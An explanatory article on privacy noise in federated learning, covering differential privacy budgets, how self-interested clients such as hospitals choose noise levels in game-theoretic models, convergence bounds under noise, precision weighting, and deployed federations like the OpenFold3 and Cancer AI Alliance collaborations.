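# Privacy noise and incentives in federated learning: how clients choose noise, what they report, and how training converges

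## What is privacy noise in federated learning, and why is it a strategic choice?

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on records that stay on its own computers and sends only the resulting changes, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates into a new shared model, called the global model, and sends it back for another round. The method suits medicine because, as Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, the total number of patients may be large, but their records are scattered across many health systems and are hard to move to one place.

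A client's update still contains information about the records used to compute it. To obscure this information, the client can add privacy noise to the update before sending it. The noise consists of random numbers drawn afresh in each round. It protects the client's patients or customers but makes the global model less accurate for everyone who uses it. Since about 2020, researchers have used game theory to study what happens when each client decides for itself how much noise to add.

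Strategic choice matters most when the clients are organisations. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) describes this case, in which the clients are hospitals, banks or companies, typically between two and a hundred, and each takes part in the whole training process. They will use the finished model themselves, and they have staff who can work out which choices serve them best. The paper contrasts this with cross-device federated learning, where the clients are phones and other small devices, sometimes millions of them. A phone owner has much less room for strategy because training can run automatically inside an app, as it does for Google's next-word prediction.

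### One round of training

In an invented example, five hospitals want a model that predicts which newly admitted patients will develop sepsis. Each has 1,000 suitable records, too few to train a good model alone, and a university computing centre runs the server.

A round begins when the server broadcasts the current global model to all five. Each hospital runs its own records through the model and computes, for every parameter, in which direction and how strongly a change would affect the prediction error. This list of numbers is the gradient, and its average over the 1,000 records is the hospital's update, g_i. Hospital i then draws one random number for each of the model's d parameters from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ_i, adds these numbers to the update, and uploads the result:

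g̃_i = g_i + n_i, with n_i ~ N(0, σ_i² I_d)

The standard deviation σ_i is the hospital's noise level. The server now aggregates. If it weights all hospitals equally, it averages the five noisy updates and moves the global model θ a small step η against that average:

θ_new = θ − (η/5)(g̃_1 + … + g̃_5)

The next round starts from θ_new. *Trading Data For Learning* (Hu and Gong, 2020) uses this scheme. In other systems, clients train for longer between uploads and send all the model parameters instead of gradients, but the noise is added at the same point.

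Suppose the true value of one entry in a hospital's update is 0.050 and its noise level is 0.02. The hospital might upload 0.071 or 0.038, and the server cannot tell how much of that is noise. Averaging reduces the noise because independent errors partly cancel. With five hospitals at the same noise level, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.02/√5, or about 0.009. The server can also weight the updates unequally. *Regulating Clients’ Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification* (Hong and Duan, 2023) weights each update by its precision, 1/σ_i², so that noisier updates count for less. The server has to know or predict the noise levels to do this.

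### What an update gives away

The hospitals need protection because their updates can reveal patient data. In the simplest case, a model predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of a patient's measurements plus a constant, and a hospital computes its update from a single patient. With squared error, the gradient for each weight is twice the prediction error times the matching measurement, and the gradient for the constant is twice the prediction error. Anyone who sees the update can divide each weight's gradient by the constant's gradient to recover the patient's measurements exactly.

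An average over 1,000 records is harder to undo, but attackers have methods for larger models and batches. Hong and Duan describe one that starts from random inputs and adjusts them until their gradients match the uploaded ones. Membership inference is a more modest attack that only tries to determine whether a certain person's record was in the training data. Even that can be damaging if the data came from an HIV clinic, for example.

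Clients can protect their updates with encryption instead of noise. Secure aggregation and homomorphic encryption let the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any single one, with little or no loss of accuracy. Huang and colleagues expect organisations to prefer homomorphic encryption for its accuracy, since they can handle the extra computing, and *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes secure aggregation as often the most practical baseline. However, Hu and Gong point out that encryption hides the updates but not what the finished model can reveal about its training data. Noise also protects the final model, because anything the server computes from noisy updates keeps their protection.

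### Differential privacy and the Gaussian mechanism

Differential privacy turns "blurring" into a guarantee that one can calculate. Take any two datasets x and y that differ in one record. A randomised procedure P is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[P(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[P(y) ∈ O] + δ

An observer sees any given set of uploads with almost the same probability whether or not a particular patient's record is in the data. The privacy budget is ε, and a larger budget means weaker protection. At ε = 0.5, one record can make a set of outputs at most about 1.65 times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ, which hospitals might set at one in 100,000.

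How much noise this takes depends on the sensitivity S, the furthest that one changed record can move the update. Hospitals can enforce a limit by clipping, which means shrinking any single record's gradient that is longer than some maximum, here 1. Replacing one record among 1,000 then moves the average by at most 2/1,000, so S = 0.002. (Hu and Gong derive a bound of the same form, 2L/m for m records, from the assumption that the loss is L-smooth. Smoothness does not give this, since it limits how fast the gradient changes as the model changes. The bound holds if L limits the length of each record's gradient.)

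The Gaussian mechanism adds noise with standard deviation

σ = cS/ε, where c ≥ √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

With δ = 0.00001, the constant c is about 4.85, and a hospital that wants ε = 0.5 for a single upload needs σ ≈ 0.019. Halving ε doubles the required noise. The theorem behind the formula covers only ε below 1. Hong and Duan rearrange the formula and use cS/σ_i as the client's privacy loss at any noise level. This is a reasonable index of exposure, but it is no longer a strict guarantee once the value exceeds 1.

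Each parameter receives noise of this size, so the total squared noise, dσ², grows with the size of the model. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that large neural networks need more noise for the same privacy and can lose much accuracy, while simpler models such as logistic regression often perform well.

### How budgets add up over rounds

Training takes many rounds, and each upload exposes the same records again. Adding up the ε and δ of every round greatly overstates the total privacy loss, so much of the literature uses zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) instead. zCDP uses Rényi divergence to measure the distance between a procedure's output distributions on two datasets that differ in one record. The divergence has an order α > 1, which sets how heavily rare outputs count. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if the divergence is at most ρα for every order α and every such pair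 of datasets.

For Gaussian noise the calculation is short. Two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ, whose centres lie a distance s apart, have a Rényi divergence of exactly αs²/(2σ²). One upload with sensitivity s therefore costs

ρ = s²/(2σ²)

Costs under zCDP simply add, even though each round's model depends on the noisy uploads before it. After T rounds the client has spent ρ = Ts²/(2σ²), and solving for the noise gives

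σ² = Ts²/(2ρ)

If each hospital has a privacy budget of ρ = 0.5 for the whole training and s = 0.002, it needs σ = 0.002 for one round, 0.01 for 25 rounds and 0.02 for 100. Quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the noise needed in each. The standard conversion ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) gives ε ≈ 5.3 at the same δ as before. If the hospital instead split that ε and δ evenly over 100 rounds and added them up, the Gaussian mechanism would need σ ≈ 0.22, eleven times as much noise for the same guarantee.

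Once T and s are fixed, choosing a budget ρ_i and choosing a noise level σ_i are the same decision. The budget is proportional to precision, 1/σ_i², while the older measure cS/σ_i is proportional to 1/σ_i. A client that halves its noise therefore doubles its privacy loss under Hong and Duan's measure, cS/σ_i, and quadruples it under Hu and Gong's, ρ_i. Models of what clients want can differ just because they measure privacy loss differently.

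### Noise from the client or from the server

The hospitals could upload exact updates and let the server average them and add noise once before releasing the new model. One record moves the average of five updates by at most s/5, so for ρ = 0.5 over 100 rounds the server needs a noise level of 0.004. If each hospital adds its own noise for the same budget, the noise level in the average is about 0.009. In general, with n equal clients, the average is √n times as noisy when the clients add the noise as when the server does.

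In return, the hospitals don't have to trust the server, because it never sees an exact update. A compromise is to use secure aggregation, where each hospital adds only a share of the noise and the server sees only the sum of the noisy updates. Each hospital's protection then depends on the others adding their shares.

A client can add noise at either of two points, and NVIDIA FLARE, a software framework for federated learning, supports both. According to its *Differential Privacy in FLARE*, a client can clip gradients and add noise to them during local training, or it can use a filter to add noise to its finished update just before sending it.

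Client-side noise also lets each participant have its own noise level. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US observes that participants in real collaborations often need different degrees of privacy, while traditional methods apply the strictest one to everyone and so add more noise than most participants need. Individual levels avoid the excess noise, but they also leave the decision to participants, who have their own interests.

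### Why the choice is strategic

When hospital i raises its noise level, it gets all the extra privacy, but all five hospitals receive the same degraded model. Under equal weighting, its noise adds σ_i²/25 to the variance of the average. If each hospital loses b for every unit of variance, hospital i loses bσ_i²/25, while the five together lose bσ_i²/5. When choosing its noise level, a self-interested hospital will ignore the four fifths of the harm that falls on the others.

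Hong and Duan write this trade-off as a cost that each client tries to make as small as possible:

J_i = (1 − α_i) · (bound on training error) + α_i · cS/σ_i

The first term depends on every client's noise, while the second depends only on the client's own. The weight α_i, between 0 and 1, measures how much the client cares about privacy compared with accuracy. Hu and Gong consider phone users, whose utility has no accuracy term. A user's utility is the payment it receives minus v_i ρ_i, where v_i is its privacy cost rate, the cost of one unit of privacy loss. Such a user would not take part without payment, but a hospital might, because it wants the model.

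Both descriptions assume that a client can trade privacy against accuracy or money in small steps. This may not fit a hospital whose lawyers have fixed a maximum privacy budget, since the hospital then has little left to choose. Someone still has to set that maximum, and *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* lists deciding how much privacy loss is acceptable among the burdens that differential privacy places on organisations.

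### The stages of the game

Most of the models follow the same sequence. First, the server announces a rule that sets the number of training rounds, the weights on the updates, and what it will pay or charge. The clients then report what the rule requires, such as their privacy cost rates or budgets, and choose their noise. Finally, the server trains the model and settles the payments. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a rule and the followers respond.

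The order of the last steps matters, and it varies between papers. In Hu and Gong's version, the server promises a total reward R, each user submits a budget ρ_i, and the server pays out R in proportion to these budgets. It then calculates each user's noise level from the budget before training starts. Nothing in the model stops a user from adding more noise than agreed after being paid. Hong and Duan's server charges clients at the end of each iteration, after it has seen their uploads.

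Backward induction solves such a game by working from the end. The server first predicts how the clients would respond to each rule it might announce, then picks the rule whose responses suit it best. The clients' responses must also form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no hospital could do better by changing its own noise while the other four keep theirs.

An equilibrium may still be bad for the group. The price of anarchy measures how bad it is by dividing the total cost at the worst equilibrium by the lowest total cost the clients could achieve together. If five hospitals have a total cost of 12 at the worst equilibrium but could achieve 8 together, the ratio is 1.5. Hong and Duan prove that without any payments, this ratio has no upper limit across the possible values of the model's parameters.

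A good mechanism should be truthful and individually rational. It is truthful if no client gains by misreporting its private information. The server does not know the privacy cost rate v_i, so a hospital might otherwise exaggerate it to get a larger reward. Truthfulness about v_i does not by itself ensure honesty about σ_i, the noise the client actually adds, which the server cannot see either. A mechanism is individually rational if no client is worse off for taking part. A hospital could instead train a model on its own 1,000 records, so a reward that only covers its privacy cost may be more than it needs to join, or less if the shared model is very noisy.

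### What working federations do

No federation documented in 2025 or 2026 appears to pay its members for adding less noise. The broadest evidence comes from *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025), which is based on interviews with 21 researchers, platform developers and staff of client organisations between May and September 2025. All of them described projects run within established relationships, under legal contracts that cover the training protocol, the use of the model and penalties for violations. Every deployment had a single trusted coordinator. Clients and platforms "do not actively consider" published incentive mechanisms, and members are usually of similar size, which makes it easier to agree on equal shares. One interviewee reported clients who received compensation, but for joining a research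 programme. One researcher wanted to test several values of ε before trusting a system that adds noise, while one platform added no noise because its collaborations did not require it. Twenty-one interviews cannot rule out exceptions, but they suggest that contracts now fill much of the role that the theory gives to payments.

One example is a federation of AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda. In 2025 the companies began jointly fine-tuning OpenFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules bound to them, on their own confidential structures. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* covered the partnership that October. Apheris, which ran the federation, describes synchronous rounds in *A new operational standard for industrial federation*. The server waited for all five companies in each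 round, partly so that each would contribute equally. The companies brought more than 20,000 structures, and according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the fine-tuned model beat the strongest public model tested by ten to eleven percentage points on two accuracy measures. The companies' reward is the model, whose weights they own. Apheris uses simulated attacks to check its models for leaks, but it doesn't report any noise levels chosen by the companies or any payments for lower noise.

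The software would allow such choices. The federation ran on NVIDIA FLARE, which lets each site's administrator set privacy filters for everything that leaves the site, according to NVIDIA FLARE's *Site Policy Management*. In earlier versions, only the researchers who designed a training job could set these filters. The developers changed this because protecting a site's data may not be in those researchers' interest. If a site sets no policy of its own, the software applies no site-level privacy control. Apheris also lets data custodians adjust noise in models that offer the option, such as statistical models, according to its *Privacy controls*. Neither document shows that the drug companies used these options for OpenFold3.

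The Cancer AI Alliance is closer to the five invented hospitals. It links Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins with the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, which coordinates the work. TechTarget reported that the alliance launched its platform on October 1, 2025. By April 2026 the platform held clinical data from over a million patients, according to The ASCO Post's *AI as Collaborator in Cancer Research and in Clinical Care*. In a study that Fred Hutch (2026) describes, each centre trains on about 70% of its data, sends back the model weights, and tests the combined model on the remaining 30%. The centres remove patients' identities from the records and keep the records behind their own firewalls, as Dana-Farber explains. The alliance's $40 million in funding, reported in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK and the Cancer AI Alliance (CAIA)*, goes to building the platform and the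 collaboration. The centres describe no payment that depends on how much noise anyone adds.

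## How does the noise clients add affect convergence?

Privacy noise limits how good the global model can become and how long training is worth continuing. For simple models, a short calculation gives both limits. Let F(θ) be the loss, meaning the prediction error of a model with parameters θ, averaged over the N clients, and let F* be its lowest possible value. The goal of training is to shrink the gap F(θ) − F*.

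The calculation assumes that F is L-smooth, meaning its slope changes by at most L per unit of distance. It also assumes that F is μ-strongly convex, meaning it is bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least μ in every direction, so it has a single lowest point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights satisfies both assumptions. Neural network losses are not convex, so they need a separate argument.

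### From one round to many

When the server weights all clients equally, it steps along the true gradient plus the average of the clients' noise. Client i's noise has variance σ_i² in each of the d parameters, and the clients draw independently, so the average noise has an expected squared length of

V = (d/N²)(σ_1² + … + σ_N²)

*QI-DPFL* (Yuan and Wang, 2024) uses the same expression to convert clients' privacy budgets into accuracy loss. Because V grows with d, a server can also reduce V by lowering the dimension of the updates, which *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (2025) does by sparsifying the model.

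Suppose the server takes a step of size η. Smoothness limits the expected loss afterwards:

E[F(θ_new)] ≤ F(θ) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇F(θ)‖² + Lη²V/2

The term with the gradient ∇F represents progress, and Lη²V/2 represents the harm from noise. The noise averages to zero, so it would do no harm on average if the loss were linear. But the loss curves upwards, so noise in one direction raises it more than equal noise in the opposite direction lowers it.

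If η is at most 1/L, the progress is at least (η/2)‖∇F(θ)‖². Strong convexity adds that the slope is steep wherever the gap is large: ‖∇F(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(θ) − F*). Putting the two together gives

gap_new ≤ (1 − ημ) · gap + Lη²V/2

Each round therefore shrinks the old gap by the factor 1 − ημ and adds a fixed amount of new damage. Later rounds shrink that damage too, so the total is a geometric series, and after T rounds

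gap_T ≤ (1 − ημ)^T · gap_0 + LηV/(2μ)

Noise sets the floor of this bound, LηV/(2μ), which longer training cannot lower, but it does not affect the convergence rate, 1 − ημ.

In an example with ten clients, the model has d = 1,000 parameters, η = 0.1, L = 1 and μ = 0.1. The starting gap shrinks by 1% per round and halves about every 69 rounds. If every client uses σ = 0.01, then V = 0.01 and the floor is 0.005. If one client raises its noise level to 0.1, its variance becomes a hundred times as large and V rises to 0.109. The floor rises to about 0.055 for all ten clients, which is about eleven times as high. The change isn't visible in the early rounds, because the gap still shrinks at 1% per round until it nears the floor.

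Halving η would halve the floor, but training would take twice as long to reach it.

The floor is a loose upper limit. For a quadratic loss with curvature λ in every direction, the expected gap under noisy training settles at exactly ηV/(2(2 − ηλ)). With V = 0.01 and any curvature between 0.1 and 1, this is about 0.00025, a twentieth of the bound's 0.005. The bound is higher because its derivation uses the largest curvature, L, for the damage from noise and the smallest, μ, for the recovery, although no single direction has both. The exact gap is still nearly proportional to V, as the bound is, so the noisy client raises both by about the same factor.

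Qi, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Protection and Statistical Efficiency Trade-Off for Federated Learning*, study linear regression, where the loss is quadratic. In the online supplement, they write the model after t rounds as a sum of the starting point, with a weight that shrinks each round, the ordinary least-squares solution, with a weight that grows, and the noise from all past rounds, with older noise counting for less. Because the noise in the latest model comes mostly from recent rounds, it helps to average the models from many rounds instead of keeping only the last. Their estimator does this, and they report that it has good statistical efficiency and preserves the privacy guarantee.

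### Decaying steps and non-convex losses

With a constant step size the model never settles, because every round adds fresh noise of the same size. If the server shrinks the steps over time, the noise in late rounds barely moves the model. Yuan and Wang use η_t = 1/(μt) in round t and bound the gap by

2L(B² + V)/(μ²T)

where B limits the length of the true gradient. Both parts now fall as 1/T, so there is no floor. In the example with σ = 0.01, the noise part is 2/T. It equals the constant-step floor of 0.005 after 400 rounds and is a tenth of that after 4,000. (A strongly convex loss becomes arbitrarily steep far from its lowest point, so the gradient can have a limit B only if the model stays within a bounded region.)

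In Yuan and Wang's model, the error floor vanishes, but clients' total privacy loss grows with the length of training because they choose a separate privacy budget for each round.

A neural network's loss has many valleys, and gradient descent may stop in any of them. Analysts therefore limit the size of the gradient instead of the gap to the optimum. Summing the one-step inequality over T rounds, without strong convexity, gives

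average of E‖∇F‖² ≤ 2(F(θ_0) − F*)/(ηT) + LηV

The structure is the same, with a part that shrinks as training continues and a floor proportional to ηV. If σ stays fixed and η falls as 1/√T, both parts fall as 1/√T.

### The best number of rounds

Clients usually have a fixed privacy budget for all of training, so the noise variance σ² must grow in proportion to the number of rounds T. Extra rounds still shrink the starting error, but they raise the error floor caused by the noise.

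If each of the ten clients has 1,000 records, a sensitivity of 0.002 and a total budget of ρ = 0.5, the required variance is σ² = 0.000004T. Starting from a gap of 1, the bound changes with T as follows, where the noise error is the part of the floor that has built up by round T.

| Rounds | Noise level σ | Starting error left | Noise error | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.010 | 0.778 | 0.001 | 0.779 |
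| 100 | 0.020 | 0.366 | 0.013 | 0.379 |
| 200 | 0.028 | 0.134 | 0.035 | 0.169 |
| 400 | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.079 | 0.097 |
| 800 | 0.057 | 0.000 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 1,600 | 0.080 | 0.000 | 0.320 | 0.320 |

The lowest value, 0.096, comes at about 384 rounds. A close approximation to the best number is

T* ≈ ln(2μ² · gap_0/(L V_1))/(ημ)

where V_1 is the value V would have if training lasted a single round. The budget appears only inside the logarithm, so it has a modest effect. Quadrupling every client's budget moves T* from about 390 to 530.

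The step size has a much larger effect. Both parts of the bound depend on η and T almost entirely through the product ηT. With η = 1, the largest step the derivation allows, the best number of rounds is 37 and the bound is 0.093, about the same as with 384 small steps. The clients upload a tenth as often and add noise of only 0.012 each time. When the noise grows with T, too large a total movement, ηT, makes the bound worse. A server that trains for more rounds and cuts its step size to match gets about the same bound.

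Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, analyse clients with unequal privacy budgets whose noise variance grows in proportion to the number of times they take part. For strongly convex losses and step sizes that fall as 1/t, they bound the square root of the gap. One part of the bound falls as 1/√T, and another rises towards a constant that more rounds cannot remove. Yuan and Wang's formula leads to the same conclusion, because V grows as fast as T here. In the example, its noise part stays at 0.08 however many rounds are run.

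For non-convex losses, Xu and colleagues use steps proportional to 1/√T. The noise term in their bound then grows as T^(1/4), so the bound eventually rises. If the steps fall as 1/T instead, the non-convex bound derived above levels off, as the strongly convex one does. Xu and colleagues' theorems also include a clipping error that the derivation here leaves out and that does not vanish with more rounds.

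Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026), in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, bound the squared distance between the trained parameters and the ones that would be best for the whole population, not just for the records at hand. This is closer to what a hospital cares about. Even without noise, this error is of order d/n, where n is the total number of records. Their bound adds a starting error that shrinks geometrically and a noise term that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They set the number of rounds at a multiple of ln(dn), which is enough to make the starting error negligible. They also prove that no iterative method with the same privacy can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

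They also express noise as lost data. They count a client with n_i records as having n_i records or roughly n_i²γ²/(d ln n), whichever is smaller. Here γ is their privacy parameter, and γ = 1 corresponds to ρ = 0.5. Ignoring constants, each of the ten clients in the example has 1,000 records but counts as having about 109. When the second number is the smaller one, doubling a client's records roughly quadruples the number it counts as having, so large hospitals lose a much smaller share of their data to privacy noise than small ones do.

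In Auddy and colleagues' simulations of Poisson and logistic regression, the error first fell with more rounds and then rose, as predicted. Results for neural networks are similar. *Differentially Private Federated Learning With Time-Adaptive Privacy Spending* (2025) tested 25, 50 and 100 rounds with three groups of clients, whose privacy budgets were ε = 10, 20 and 30. Neither its scheme nor the comparison method improved consistently as the rounds increased.

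One remedy is a better starting point. In Auddy and colleagues' method, clients first train alone and average their results once before the usual rounds begin. The number of these rounds then depends on the logarithm of the number of clients instead of the number of records. For ten clients, 10,000 records, 1,000 parameters and L/μ = 10, their formulas give about 136 rounds instead of 951. Both figures are large because the theorem gives a sufficient number of rounds, not the best one. The first stage uses half the clients' privacy budget, but the reduction in rounds more than makes up for this.

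Uploading less often without taking fewer training steps does not help in the same way. *Optimal Strategies for Federated Learning Maintaining Client Privacy* (2025) proves that, for a fixed total number of noisy steps, clients get the best performance by taking one step before each upload. The noise in each step depends on that total, regardless of when clients upload.

When the clients are phones, each one joins only some rounds, so the noise has to cover the largest number of times any phone might take part. Each time that maximum rises by one, the signal-to-noise ratio drops suddenly. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), which covers models for Google's Gboard keyboard, recommends ending training just before such a drop. It treats the number of rounds as a separate problem for each model, and its experiments used only one configuration per model. When the clients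 are hospitals that all join every round, the noise grows smoothly, without these drops.

### Weighting clients by their precision

Equal weights let one noisy client spoil the average. If the server gives client i the weight w_i, and the weights add up to 1, the noise in the average becomes V = d(w_1²σ_1² + … + w_N²σ_N²). Minimising this gives weights proportional to precision:

w_i = (1/σ_i²)/(1/σ_1² + … + 1/σ_N²), and V = d/(1/σ_1² + … + 1/σ_N²)

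In the example, the nine quiet clients each have a precision of 10,000 and the noisy one has 100, so V is 0.0111 and the floor is 0.00555, compared with 0.055 under equal weights. The noisy client's weight is about 0.1%. Leaving it out would give a floor of 0.00556, so its update contributes almost nothing.

Hong and Duan reach the same rule by maximum likelihood. They treat the uploads as noisy measurements of one true value and choose the value that makes the uploads most probable. For a loss that is convex and L-smooth, but not necessarily strongly convex, they bound the gap by

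κΔ(1 + Δ/(2L)), with Δ = (1/σ_1² + … + 1/σ_N²)^(−1/2) and κ = 16‖θ_0 − θ*‖

where θ* is the best model. The bound holds for η = 1/L and T = L‖θ_0 − θ*‖/Δ, so noisier clients mean fewer rounds. With a starting distance of 1 and the one noisy client, Δ is 0.0033, training stops after 300 rounds, and the bound is 0.053. Putting the equal-weight average's standard deviation into the same formula gives 0.168.

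However, Δ is the standard deviation of the noise in one parameter, and the noise in a model with d parameters has a typical length of √d·Δ. Including the factor √d raises the bound in the example to about 1.8, although the starting gap can be at most 0.5. For a model of this size, the bound shows the direction in which noise changes the error, but its value is a poor guide to the accuracy a hospital would see. Its form matters more, because Hong and Duan use that form as the error term in each client's cost.

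If the server mistook the noisy client for a low-noise one, the rule would weight all ten clients equally and the floor would return to 0.055.

### When clients' data differ

Inverse-variance weights are optimal only if every client's true update estimates the same thing. Hospitals with different patients, for example, have different losses F_i. A server using the weights w_i then trains towards the model with the lowest weighted loss w_1F_1 + … + w_NF_N, which differs from the model with the lowest average loss.

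Suppose the losses are quadratic with a curvature of 1 along one parameter. Nine hospitals would do best with this parameter at 0, and the noisy tenth hospital, which treats unusual patients, would do best with it at a. Equal weights lead to 0.1a, the best value for the ten together. Inverse-variance weights lead to about 0.001a, and this shift raises the average loss by about 0.0049a². These weights also reduce the loss from noise by about 0.0025. They are therefore worse for the group once a exceeds about 0.7, and worse for the tenth hospital whenever a is large enough that noise doesn't matter.

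A client that adds very little noise causes the opposite problem. If one client uses σ = 0.001 and the other nine use 0.01, it gets 92% of the weight. Because the rule ignores the error that comes from having few records, the model then learns mostly from that client's 1,000 records, even if all ten hospitals have similar patients. Auddy and colleagues' optimal weights avoid this because they are proportional to the inverse of the total variance, which is the sampling variance plus the noise variance. In their setting, clients have different numbers of records and share one privacy level, but the same reasoning applies when the noise levels differ.

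An earlier analysis, *The Power of Bias* (2024), considers a server that chooses how often to select each client. Its convergence bound has separate terms for differences between clients' data, for selecting some clients more often than others, and for noise. When all clients' data have the same distribution, only the noise term remains, so the server can freely favour clients that add less noise. Otherwise, favouring them helps only if the reduction in noise outweighs the bias it introduces.

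Xu and colleagues treat this trade-off as an optimisation problem. The server chooses selection probabilities p_k to keep two quantities small: the distance between these probabilities and the clients' shares of the data, and a noise term proportional to the sum of p_k²c_k, where c_k is larger for clients with smaller budgets or fewer records. Minimising the noise term alone would again give inverse-variance weights, and including the distance moves them back towards the data shares. At the optimum every client keeps a positive probability, however strict its budget. The server must learn the clients' budgets before training, so the method depends on honest reports.

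In *LAPA-based Dynamic Privacy Optimization for Wireless Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Environments*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) also adjust the weights for differences in data and for the quality of each device's connection. In their method, an algorithm sets each device's noise instead of the client choosing it.

### What the experiments measured

*Noise-Aware Algorithm for Heterogeneous Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Malekmohammadi, Yu and Cao, 2024) provides the most direct test of inverse-variance weighting. The server does not know the clients' noise levels, so it estimates them. It places the clients' updates side by side in a matrix, uses robust principal component analysis to separate a shared pattern from the noise, and weights each client by the inverse of its estimated noise variance.

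Twenty clients trained an image classifier with budgets drawn from nine different distributions and batch sizes between 16 and 128. Malekmohammadi and colleagues measured the noise variance per parameter in the combined update after the first round on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. For three of the nine distributions they found:

| Weighting rule | Distribution 1 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 6 |
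|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to data size (here equal) | 1.27 | 16.28 | 70.71 |
| Proportional to ε | 1.02 | 0.92 | 28.29 |
| Inverse of estimated variance | 0.27 | 0.07 | 7.62 |
| Inverse of true variance | 0.27 | 0.07 | 7.60 |

The estimates are almost as good as the true values. Weighting by the privacy budget ε does worse because a client's noise also depends strongly on its batch size, so two clients with the same ε can send updates of very different quality. When every client had to follow the strictest budget, the variance for distribution 6 was 1,868. The methods with more noise also needed smaller learning rates to keep training from diverging, as expected from a floor proportional to ηV.

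Reducing noise did not always improve accuracy. In another experiment, 60 clients trained on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and each client had at most eight of the ten digits. The inverse-variance method had the highest accuracy for five of the nine budget distributions. For distribution 3 it reached 80.8%, while weighting by data size reached 83.1% and weighting by ε 84.4%, even though inverse-variance weights had cut the noise more than 200-fold for the same distribution on FashionMNIST. The experiment does not separate two possible causes: the greater weight given to clients with less noise, and errors in the noise estimates, which rely on the clients' updates sharing a common pattern.

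Xu and colleagues compared their selection rule with two others, one that selects clients in proportion to their data size and one that favours clients with the largest losses. Ten clients took part in each round, with ε drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On MNIST with identically distributed data, their rule reached 68.7% accuracy, against 28.0% for selection by data size and 32.7% for selection by loss. With the most uneven data, the figures were 67.6%, 14.9% and 18.6%, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

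These gaps are so wide partly because of the budgets. The required variance grows roughly as 1/ε² for small ε, so the noise from a few clients with budgets near zero can dominate an average that does not give them less weight. The budgets were less extreme on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. There, the rule gained about ten percentage points when 30% of clients had budgets around 0.5 and the rest around 10, and about four points when the budgets were around 2 and 8.

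Xu and colleagues' experiments test the rule they derived from their bound, not the bound's numerical value. Nobody knows the smoothness constant L of a neural network in advance, so they replaced the part of the formula that contains it with a parameter they tuned during training.

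## How much noise do clients add when nobody pays them?

The calculations so far took each client's noise level as fixed. In Hong and Duan's game the clients choose it, and without payments each of them minimises only its own cost. With the linear part of their error bound, the cost of client i is

J_i = (1 − α_i) · κΔ + α_i · cS/σ_i

Δ is the noise level of the combined update, κ converts it into training error, and α_i is again the client's sensitivity to privacy.

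How much noise unpaid clients add depends heavily on how the server weights them. If it weights them equally, N identical clients each add √N times as much noise as would be best for the group. If it bases the weights on the noise clients actually add, all but one do best by adding unlimited noise.

### Identical clients with equal weights

Under equal weights, Δ = (1/N)√(σ_1² + … + σ_N²). Suppose all N clients have the same α and the same noise level σ, and one of them considers adding a little more. Its extra noise raises Δ at the rate N^(−3/2), and its privacy loss falls at the rate cS/σ². The client stops where the two effects on its cost balance:

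(1 − α)κ/N^(3/2) = αcS/σ², so σ_eq = N^(3/4) · √(αcS/((1 − α)κ))

If all clients raised their noise together, Δ would rise at the rate N^(−1/2), which is N times as fast. Balancing that harm against the same privacy gain gives the social optimum:

σ_opt = N^(1/4) · √(αcS/((1 − α)κ))

The equilibrium noise is therefore √N times the optimal noise. The balance point minimizes J_i for each client because, under equal weights, both terms of J_i are convex in σ_i. It is also the only equilibrium.

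With α = ½ and κ = cS = 1, in arbitrary units, each of 16 clients chooses σ = 8, although the group would do best with σ = 2. In equilibrium, a client loses 0.5 · 8/4 = 1 from the poor model and 0.5/8 = 0.0625 from reduced privacy, or 1.0625 in total. At the optimum, it would lose 0.25 from each, or 0.5 in total.

| Clients | Equilibrium σ | Optimal σ | Equilibrium cost per client | Optimal cost per client | Ratio |
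|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 3.2 | 1.60 | 0.32 | 5.1 |

The ratio is (√N + 1/√N)/2, which grows without limit as N increases. The error also grows with the federation, with Δ proportional to N^(1/4) in equilibrium, because clients respond to the additional averaging by adding more noise than it removes. In this example the cost per client is lowest with three clients, and each client beyond the third makes the others worse off.

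This result still holds when the error bound includes its quadratic part. Clients then add somewhat less noise, which grows as N^(2/3) instead of N^(3/4) for large N. But the quadratic part also makes the remaining noise more harmful, so the cost ratio grows slightly faster, as N^(7/12).

Under equal weights, σ_i³ is proportional to α_i/(1 − α_i), so a client that cares more about privacy adds more noise. A single client with extreme sensitivity can raise the total cost far above the minimum. For two clients with α = ½ and α = 0.99, the total cost in equilibrium is 2.7 times the minimum. If the second client has α = 0.9999, the ratio is about 25, and the first client bears nearly all of the cost.

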